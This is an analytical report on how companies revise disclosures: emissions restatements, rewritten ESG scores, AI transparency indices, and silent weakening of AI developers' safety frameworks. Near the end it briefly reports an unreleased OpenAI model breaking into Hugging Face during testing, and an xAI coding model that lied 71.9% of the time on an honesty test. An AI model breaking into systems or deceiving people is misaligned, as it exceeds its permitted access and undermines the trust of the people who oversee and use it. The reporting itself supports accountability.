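The best evidence for this comes from Aobdia and colleagues, who counted how often listed and private companies changed an earlier Scope 1 figure by at least 5%. In March 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, asked for public comments on climate reporting, a sign that it might soon make such reporting compulsory. Private companies that report to CDP are a useful comparison group because the SEC does not regulate them.

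| | Restated in an average year, before 2021 | Restated in an average year, 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 439 public companies | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| 108 private companies | 1.7% | 4.1% |

The rate rose by 9.6 percentage points among public companies and 2.4 points among private ones. After statistical adjustments, the difference between the two groups was 6.1 points. These rates are far lower than 58% partly because they leave out small changes and cover only Scope 1 figures given to CDP. The errors were probably there before 2021, and public companies looked for them once they expected a regulator to ask. Those that corrected their emissions upwards later invested more in reducing them.

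The SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 but stopped defending it in court a year later, so American companies may now have less reason to look.

Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 53 countries. After governments made ESG reporting compulsory, outside monitors detected more misleading statements, particularly from large companies and where scrutiny was stronger. The laws more likely gave the monitors something to check than made companies less honest.

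Ranking companies by how few corrections they make would therefore be a mistake, because a company that never checks its old figures would come first. The direction and size of the corrections are more informative, as is whether the company announced them. In an interview for OneStop ESG's *Harvard Study Finds 74% of S&P 500 Companies Revised Their Emissions*, Rouen said that companies often revise figures without announcing it. He advised them to publish a policy in advance, such as restating only errors above 5%, and to explain every change in a footnote.

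### When the old scores vanish

Readers need the original figure to judge a correction. Many investors rely on ESG scores, which specialist firms calculate from company reports and other data. Refinitiv, one of the main providers, rewrote its past scores, and outsiders could measure the change only because they had saved the earlier versions.

*Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compares two downloads of Refinitiv's scores for the same companies from 2011 to 2017, one made in September 2018 and the other two years later. The median change was a fall of 18% in the overall score and 44% in the environmental score. Only about 70% of the companies in the top tenth in the first download were still there in the second.

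Refinitiv had announced a new scoring method in April 2020. Among other changes, a company now scored zero instead of half a mark for leaving a yes-or-no question unanswered, which is reasonable. Recalculating earlier years was also reasonable, and compilers of greenhouse gas inventories are supposed to do the same when they change a method. Refinitiv's mistake was to replace the old scores instead of publishing the new ones beside them.

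The old scores had no detectable link with how a company's shares later performed. With the new scores, shares in companies whose combined environmental and social score was one standard deviation higher returned about 0.94 percentage points more a year. An investor testing a strategy on the new data would conclude that buying high-scoring companies had paid off, although nobody could have used those scores at the time. Berg and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, because investors prefer scores that seem to predict returns. They found that when the scores were rewritten, companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to get better environmental and social scores for that year. This fits their suspicion but does not prove it, since successful companies may also have answered more of the questions.

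Refinitiv also kept rewriting past scores without announcing it. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the scores for 2011 to 2017 changed, although Refinitiv had told users a year earlier that it did not alter scores more than three years old. The underlying data had changed for only 6% of companies. Most of the score changes were small, and some may have occurred because Refinitiv ranks companies against one another, so correcting one company's data can change its rivals' scores. In January 2021, Refinitiv had started offering the original versions of its data for an additional subscription.

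### Limited and reasonable assurance

A company can also pay for assurance, an outside professional's opinion on whether its report is correct. For reasonable assurance, which is like a financial audit, the professional tests the records and controls thoroughly enough to say that the report is correct in all important respects. Limited assurance involves less work, mostly asking questions and looking for implausible figures, and the professional says only that they found nothing to suggest the report was wrong.

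Suppose the company with three plants has always forgotten to count its backup generators. Its total will look consistent with last year's, so it may well pass a limited check. Someone doing a reasonable check would be more likely to trace the fuel invoices and ask where the extra diesel went.

Several studies suggest that assurance helps. *Carbon Accounting Quality* (Gipper, Sequeira and Shi, 2024) compared companies' reported emissions with a statistical model's predictions. Companies with assurance came closer to the predictions, especially if the check was thorough, and reporting improved after three EU countries made assurance compulsory. *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024) found that companies with assurance reported 9.5% more carbon for their size than their peers, and later reduced it by 3.3%. They may have reported more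 because checkers found emissions that other companies miss. In the SEC study, companies that already had assurance made fewer upward corrections.

Other results are less encouraging about assurance. In the study by Cohen, Rouen and Sachdeva, assurance did not explain which companies revised their figures. Gipper and colleagues, whose research also covered mergers, examined 480 climate controversies, such as a company being publicly named as a major polluter. For four years afterwards, the companies tended to report lower emissions than their production would predict, and most had not taken costly steps to cut emissions. More of them bought assurance after the controversy, but this made no difference unless the board also oversaw climate matters. One likely reason, explained in Foster School of Business' *After Climate Scandals, Some Companies Don’t Fix Emissions—They Fix the Numbers*, is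 that the managers who wanted a low figure often hired the checkers.

These studies suggest that assurance works best when it is thorough and independent of the managers whose figures are being checked. A company that buys a light check to repair its reputation may gain little beyond the certificate itself.

The European Union has nevertheless settled for limited assurance. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive originally covered far more companies and allowed for a later move to reasonable assurance. In 2025 the EU postponed many companies' first reports, and in February 2026 it published a directive, Omnibus I, that limited the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million. Member states have until March 2027 to write this into national law, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away*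 (2026). EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026) reported in July that the European Commission had adopted revised reporting standards, and XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law* records that they have since taken effect.

Omnibus I removed the option to require reasonable assurance later. The Commission is still working out what a limited check must involve, and its consultation on draft standards runs until January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026).

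### Keeping an AI developer's record straight

An AI developer should decide before testing which models, in-house uses and categories of danger its yearly report will cover, and which earlier model it will use for comparison. If it changes any of these, it should give figures on both the old and the new basis for at least one year. It should list every target from its earlier reports each year until it can mark the target as met, missed or withdrawn, with the date and the reason. It should never overwrite a published figure. If the invented developer discovers that its model complied with 15 of the 400 requests in year one, not the 12 it reported, it should print both numbers, explain the difference and leave the original report online, and someone else should also keep a copy.

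## Annual disclosure exercises for AI developers: the Transparency Index and the Hiroshima framework

Researchers could trace vanished emissions targets because CDP sends companies a questionnaire every year. AI developers now have two yearly exercises of this kind. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to grade how much developers publish (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model). Since 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published developers' answers to a questionnaire about how they manage risk. The organisers of both have already rewritten their questions once, which makes it hard to tell whether developers have become more or less open.

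### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Index has 100 indicators, each covering one piece of information, such as how much computing power a company used to train its main model. The company gets a point for each indicator if it has published enough of that information. In the 2025 version, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model itself, including its safety tests, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company forbids.

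To produce the scores in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 developers to report on their flagship models, and seven did. The team added six companies that were too important to leave out, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, and wrote those reports themselves from public documents. Two team members then graded each of the 1,300 answers separately. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion.

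Companies had a week to send a first reply to their draft scores, and many followed it with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its answers on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The final average was 40.7, so nearly a quarter of all the points came from this stage. A company's score evidently depends a good deal on how much effort its staff put into the process.

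### Did developers become less open?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rounds to 41. Developers appear to have become more open and then less so, but the scoring criteria and other things had also changed by 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the earlier progress "has deteriorated". Stanford University (2025) announced the drop more cautiously, "with this change in criteria in mind".

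In 2023, the Index team wrote every report from public documents. In 2024, the companies wrote their own and disclosed previously unpublished facts for an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of that year's 21-point rise therefore came from asking companies for information they hadn't published. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25.

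Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points and the others averaged 3.5, a much smaller gap than in the total scores. The team also ran an AI agent over the same six companies' documents, and the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on about 13 indicators per company.

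The companies in the Index changed as well. The published scores are enough to work out roughly how much difference this made.

| Companies compared | Average, 2024 | Average, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in that year's Index (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven of those nine that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

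(Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores for Meta, 31 and 28, and for Anthropic, 46 and 43. Only the higher figures produce their average of 40.69, so the table uses those.)

The fall in the average score shrinks by about two-thirds when only the nine companies scored both times are compared. The five companies that left after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Almost all of the remaining fall disappears in the bottom row.

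But that row probably understates the change because it leaves out companies that stopped cooperating. The share of developers that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, which is itself a loss of openness. The French company Mistral was among those that stopped, and its score fell from 55 to 18. Although the average changed little, some companies' scores rose or fell sharply. IBM rose by 31 points and the business software company Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and OpenAI by 14.

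Even the bottom row compares answers to different questions. Only nine of the 2025 indicators were unchanged. Another 55 were new, and the team made the remaining 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones. Some became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Others became easier, since a company now has to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data and can earn some points by explaining that a supplier holds the figure.

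Nobody can say how many points these changes added or removed. The team could have measured this by grading one year's reports on both sets of indicators, much as compilers of greenhouse gas inventories do with the overlap method. But companies would have had to answer up to 91 more questions, and one had already declined to take part because its staff were too busy.

### Answers that vanished

Individual answers are better evidence of changes in disclosure than averages are. If a company answered a question in 2024 and refused to answer the same one in 2025, changes elsewhere in the Index cannot explain the refusal. Wan and colleagues give five examples of companies disclosing less than before.

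| Company | Subject | Answer in 2024 | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | None |
| OpenAI | Who supplied the computing power | Microsoft Azure | None |
| Amazon | How it introduces new versions | Would notify customers and give them time to switch | Does not publish its procedure, but labels each model with a lifecycle stage |
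| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 A100 chips | 7.38 million hours on H100 chips, without the number of chips |
| Mistral | Whether anyone can download the model | Yes | No |

The examples from AI21 and OpenAI are the clearest. AI21 also stopped reporting its training compute, which it had put at 6 × 10²³ calculations in 2024, and its electricity use, which had been 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. Meta's example is weaker, because chip-hours are arguably a better measure of the scale of training than the number of chips. Mistral answered the question fully in both years. It became less open by keeping its new flagship model closed, but it did not hide anything about that decision.

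In each case, the company was also reporting on a newer model. AI21 did not withdraw the old figure, but it gave no equivalent for the new model, so readers can't compare the two.

Two further examples concern safety more directly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how staff and software looked for misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned repeat offenders. Its card for o3 included little on this subject beyond a remark that the model can refuse to generate an image. The technical report on Llama 2 listed the categories of harmful content Meta had considered, including terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical advice, but Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

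A company can also give a vaguer answer than it did the year before without losing a point. In 2024, AI21 said it had trained its model on 768 chips of one type and 2,048 of another. In 2025, it reported "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60:40 between two manufacturers.

Wan and colleagues selected these examples, which therefore do not show whether companies withdrew more answers than they added. Companies have also become more willing to admit that they are withholding information. Amazon admitted this for 33 indicators, Google for 30 and Anthropic for 27. Google often gave reasons, for instance that details of its computing power could help competitors work out its methods.

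### What a point is worth

Like the checklist studies, the Index measures completeness, not accuracy. For instance, IBM earned a point for publishing scores on a safety test called ATTAQ, which ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception. It would have earned the same point for worse scores, or for invented ones. IBM labelled these results "Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct", but the flagship model in the Index was Granite 3.3. IBM may have had a good reason for this, such as a close similarity between the two versions, but a reader cannot tell from the scores how the newer one behaves.

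IBM's total of 95 is the highest in the Index's history. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples the team sent to companies. This makes the answers easier to compare, and also suggests that careful form-filling helps a company's score.

The total score is a poor measure of safety testing, because only ten of the 100 indicators cover risks (five) and safeguards (five). OpenAI scored just 35 overall but earned three points for risks and four for safeguards. Writer scored 72 overall but earned two points in each group. Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time: AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. The ten risk and safeguard indicators are a sound basis for judging a safety report, and the overall ranking is not.

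### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The Hiroshima AI Process began in 2023 under Japan's presidency of the G7, when the member countries adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD launched a questionnaire about the code in February 2025. The process has no scores, but the OECD invites organisations to update their answers every year.

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions under seven themes, from identifying risks to benefiting society. It asks how the organisation "conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)" before a model leaves development. (Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.) It also asks whether the organisation uses measurements to evaluate risk, how test results affect what it does next, and when it tests in secure environments. It does not ask for the results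 themselves, but it does ask whether the organisation publishes them elsewhere. The form ends with a box to confirm that the answers are truthful to the best of the organisation's knowledge.

By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported under the Hiroshima framework, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The study says the OECD's first review, from September 2025, covered 20 reports. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* puts the number at 25, but that is more than the study counted two months after the review came out.

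Bogen and colleagues found the answers informative but "high-level and difficult to verify". Few organisations gave error rates or other results for the safety tests they described. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned.

An outsider who put a company's 2025 answers on testing beside its later ones would therefore have little to compare. The invented developer, which dropped its worst category of harmful requests in year two, could truthfully have given the same answers in both years:

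| Subject | Year one | Year two | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | "We send the model harmful requests" | The same | Whether the company still says it tests |
| Measurements | "We calculate how often it complies" | The same | Whether it still says it measures |
| Further details | Link to its testing policy | The same link | Whether the policy has changed, if somebody saved the old page |

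The last row is a problem because a third of the 24 reports relied heavily on links. If a company edits a linked page, someone who follows the link from its 2025 report a year later will read the new text without knowing it has changed.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. OECD (2026) describes it as simpler and more structured, especially for small companies. The questionnaire now distinguishes organisations that develop models from those that build applications and those that use other companies' systems, so each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also covers newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice.

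Of the 31 organisations that reported under the new questions between June and September 2026, 26 build or use AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 20 of these 26 describe specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight assess the whole system, including the tools and data the agent can reach. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how well the practices work. They also can't show a trend, because the first version's questions didn't mention agents.

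More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Only 31 reports were in by the end of September, so at least 20 of those pledges were probably still unmet. The OECD has moved the cut-off for its next review from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

### Open questions or comparable answers?

Bogen and colleagues explain why the first version left organisations so much freedom. The 24 that answered included 18 large companies and three with fewer than ten employees. Some only advised others or used AI built by others. TELUS Digital, for example, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. A rigid form could have forced such companies to give irrelevant or misleading answers. Because participation is voluntary, demanding a lot of detail might also have put organisations off.

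The reports are hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. A company with unusually good practices gains little from reporting them if outsiders can't see that they are better than its competitors', and companies with weaker practices may prefer that outsiders can't compare them. Some of the largest developers, which had plenty of material and staff, gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to their own policies and system cards instead.

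A more structured form might attract small companies as well as produce better data. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that open questions also discourage companies, because staff have to spend time deciding what to include. In the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, organisations from the first round suggested drop-down menus and separate sections for different roles. Bogen and colleagues recommend a mix of structured and open questions, with some figures, and want companies to say which parts of a report an outsider has audited.

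The same organisations suggested revising the questionnaire every year to keep up with the technology. This would give the Hiroshima reports the Index's problem every year. The OECD could avoid it by keeping a small core of questions the same for several years, including how many tests a company ran and what the results were, and revising only the rest.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

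A disclosure exercise can also check whether companies kept their promises. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the Index's researchers worked on the study.

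The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Two researchers graded every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, well below the Index's agreement rate of 89.4%. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, some of which were as vague as "protecting children".

If an indicator did not apply to a company, the company still got the point. Anthropic, for instance, received all four points on labelling AI-generated sound and images, although it made no models that produce them. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 24 of 30 (80%) to 20 of 26 (77%). The four points would help a low-scoring company more. One that earned six of the other 26 points would rise from 23% to 33%.

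The companies scored lowest on securing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The averages differ because Palantir's score is 0% in one part of the paper and 100% in another. The overall average rounds to 53% either way. Readers can trace the discrepancy because Wang and colleagues published all 480 individual scores. Most AI developers publish less detail about their safety tests.

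Even the correct average would not show how well the companies protect their weights. The companies had promised to secure the weights but not to publish how, and a company may reasonably worry that a detailed description would help thieves. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security that says nothing about it gets the same score as a company with no security. Another company might earn points by describing good precautions that its staff ignore.

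The 2025 Index suggests that some of the companies that scored zero had protections they hadn't disclosed. Eight of its 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues say that the Index led some to do so for the first time. IBM scored 0% on this commitment in the White House study but earned the 2025 Index's point for describing its protections. IBM is much more likely to have disclosed too little before than to have built all of its security in a few months.

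Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would be enough to show they were met, and that companies report on each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. For practices that are risky to describe in public, companies could give one of three answers: "we do this, and here is the evidence", "we do this, and a named outsider has inspected it privately", or "we do not do this".

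## Safety frameworks: tracing what changes from one version to the next

Researchers could check companies against the White House commitments more than a year later because the wording had stayed the same, but a developer can rewrite its own safety framework at any time. Readers and auditors who see only the latest version will not know what the company used to promise, so they will miss any rules it has loosened.

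Developers usually publish some explanation with a new version. In *Silent Revision*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how many of the changes readers could learn about from these explanations. No registry keeps old versions of safety frameworks, so Zhu collected them from developers' websites and the Internet Archive. The collection has 43 files, each with a hash that anyone can check, and covers all twelve developers that have published a framework. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced twelve of their revisions in full.

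### Following one promise

Zhu counted a sentence as a commitment if the company undertook to do something, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". For each commitment in the old version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the new one to see whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu then searched the new version for commitments with no counterpart in the old one. The study covered 710 commitments.

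Many edits make no practical difference. An edit is material if it changes what a commitment requires, when it applies or whom it binds. Replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, but replacing it with "we commit to" is not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, unlike dropping one that followed "for example", because the company had promised to cover everything on the "including" list.

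Zhu classified each material change by what a reader would learn from the company's explanation alone. Zhu counted a change as announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, partly announced if the company named the commitment or the group it belonged to without saying how it had changed, and silent otherwise.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | Developer's explanation | Zhu's verdict |
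|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (2026) | No release of a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold | Release allowed if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research: progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Threshold definitions "sharpened" | Partly announced |
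| OpenAI (2025) | Will "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Nothing in a list of twelve changes | Silent |

Google DeepMind had given the doubling only as an example, but it gave readers a specific figure to measure against. Without it, the company and its critics could disagree indefinitely about whether a 50% speed-up is "substantial".

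### The silent revision rate

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company did not identify in its explanation. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an explanation. The other four were all by xAI, which published no explanations. Zhu found 392 material changes in the eight explained revisions. The companies announced 140 of them, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118.

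Strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 252 / 392 = 64%

Lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

| Revision | Form of explanation | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
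| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

Which rate to use depends on the reader. A researcher who has both versions open can use a partial announcement to find the change, so the lenient rate is closer to the share of changes that researcher would miss. A journalist or customer who reads only the explanation would miss nearly two-thirds of the changes.

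### Weaker, stronger and new

Across all twelve revisions, companies made 306 material changes to commitments they already had. In 230 of these (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if a change made it stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments, which had no earlier version to compare with. Including them lowers the share of changes that loosened something to 48%. But Zhu's count gives every change the same weight, and a new commitment may be worth very little. A company could add ten things it "may consider" while dropping one thing it had promised never to do.

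The count therefore can't show whether a framework improved overall. OpenAI's 2025 revision materially changed 32 existing commitments and loosened 30 of them. Yet AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version "clearly better", though still "totally inadequate", partly because OpenAI now gave prominence to the risk from misaligned models used inside the company, which had previously received a single sentence.

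On the strict reading, Zhu found that 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The full counts support a narrower conclusion than that companies hide bad news.

| | Weakened, removed or moved (187) | Strengthened (54) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 57 (30%) | 26 (48%) |
| Partly announced | 69 (37%) | 12 (22%) |
| Silent | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) |

Companies were almost equally likely to leave out a weakened commitment and a strengthened one. When they did mention a change, they usually said that a stronger commitment was stronger, but often said only that a weaker one had changed.

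### Redlines, lists and blog posts

When developers revise a safety framework, some publish a changelog and some write a blog post about their reasons. Anthropic often publishes a redline, a copy of the framework with every insertion and deletion marked.

Lists left slightly fewer changes silent than prose did, 61% against 70% on the strict reading, but with only eight revisions this difference could be chance. Long explanations were not noticeably better than short ones. Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 and left 67% of the changes silent, whereas Google DeepMind used 358 words for version 3.1 and had the lowest strict rate. Zhu found that companies that listed more items tended to have lower rates. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each listed six items, yet their strict rates were 48% and 86%.

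A redline always scores zero because it shows every edit. To see how much this helps in practice, Zhu traced one revision that had a redline, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1. Anthropic told readers that it had clarified two passages without significantly changing the substance and made smaller edits for style. Zhu counted five material changes, four of which weakened the framework. The redline shows all five, but a reader with only Anthropic's written explanations would have missed two of them on the strict reading. One concerned which in-house models a risk report has to cover, and even the redline doesn't make clear whether that rule became tighter or looser.

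Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, which had more material changes than any other revision Zhu traced. A redline might not have helped much for that version, because Anthropic rewrote the whole document and almost every line would have been marked. For a rewrite, readers need a list of the old commitments and what happened to each.

### Claude as the coder

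Anthropic's language model Claude first coded all 710 commitments, following written rules. Zhu reviewed 244 of the results one by one and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Zhu then had Claude repeat the coding three times and re-examined the 249 commitments on which any repeat run disagreed with the earlier verdict. No second person coded the changes independently.

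This second look lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is more dependable.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but agreement beyond chance on whether the company had announced them was only 0.59 and 0.60 out of 1, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The finding that companies are vaguer about weakenings depends on that distinction, so it is less secure than the overall strict rate.

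All the models that did the coding came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, and they may share blind spots. Zhu has published the sample and the rules, so other people can code the sample themselves, which would probably be the most useful next check.

The rate of silent changes also depends on how finely someone divides the text. Suppose a company loosens five related commitments in one section and clearly announces only one of them. Then 80% of the changes are silent if we count by commitment, but none are if we count by section and let one clear announcement cover the whole section. Zhu recounted the eight revisions by section, using this generous rule. The strict rate fell to 49%, so about half of the changed sections still had no clear announcement, and the lenient rate fell to 20%.

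### Why developers loosen their commitments

Leaving a change out of a changelog is not evidence that a company meant to deceive. Zhu points out that the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new rules they worked on. Companies have also openly explained some of their largest retreats from earlier commitments.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that Anthropic's original framework committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026 and gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more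 slowly than it had hoped. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which Gallagher quotes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. If he is right about the pressure, relaxing a strict commitment could make a company's test reports more honest. Gallagher instead concludes that companies which write their own rules will drift towards the weakest ones, and that outsiders should set the standards.

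Anthropic made a smaller change for a more practical reason. In 2024, it admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes testing worse. The argument is reasonable, and readers can judge it because Anthropic disclosed both the missed deadline and the new interval.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported the new policy the next day. In the same revision, OpenAI also loosened its commitment to government access without saying so, which made that change much easier for reporters to overlook.

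### A duty to list every change

California and the European Union already require developers to explain revisions to their safety frameworks, but a company can give its reasons without identifying each change. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text.

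Microsoft's 2026 revision shows how little extra work this could involve. The company used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Its changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Under Zhu's proposal, it might read "We will now discuss improvements at least every twelve months instead of every six (weaker)".

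A company could still follow such a rule in form alone. Zhu warns that it might publish a redline with hundreds of marked edits and leave readers to work out which ones matter. It could also call a loosened rule a clarification and leave it off the list, or explain why a rule changed without saying whether it became stricter or looser. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy new laws, with a changelog entry for each of its four versions. In one entry, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers cannot tell from this whether the tiers became stricter. When Zhu looked for the three earlier versions, Anthropic had withdrawn them, so nobody without a saved copy could check.

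These evasions would be harder if developers had to publish both a redline and a list of changes, and keep the old versions online. An outsider could then check whether every passage marked in the redline was either on the list or plainly editorial. The redline for version 3.1 has only 15 marked passages, six of them editorial.

Anthropic already does something similar for the goals in its safety roadmap, a set of public targets that it does not treat as binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that it has completed or significantly changed. One goal, from February 2026, was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as the outside hackers it pays to do so. The page gives the target date (January 2027), the date Anthropic says it met the goal (6 October 2026) and the date it took the goal off the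 roadmap (19 October). It is easy to be this open about a success, so the real test will be whether Anthropic is as open about a goal it misses.

OpenAI will soon have an opportunity to adopt the practice. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would revise its framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that this followed a security incident in which one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The new version may well be stricter about monitoring, but only a full list of changes would make it easy to see whether OpenAI had relaxed other parts of the framework.

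### Same version number, different text

A developer can also replace a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such cases, involving seven developers. Most were harmless, such as a corrected surname, a repaired link or better punctuation.

The exception was Meta's version 1.1, which the company published in February 2025 and by late March had replaced with a different text under the same version number. Two accurate quotations from version 1.1 could therefore differ on which models it covered. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled its rivals. It also changed the condition under which it would withhold a model.

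Outsiders can catch such changes only if somebody saves the documents regularly. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, runs a public log called Watchtower that records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and cases where a company appears to have broken its own rules.

One of these involved xAI, which in August 2025 published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026, xAI replaced the numerical limit with general criteria and published no account of the change, as Zhu found by comparing the texts. Someone who reads only the current framework will not find the limit that the coding model exceeded.

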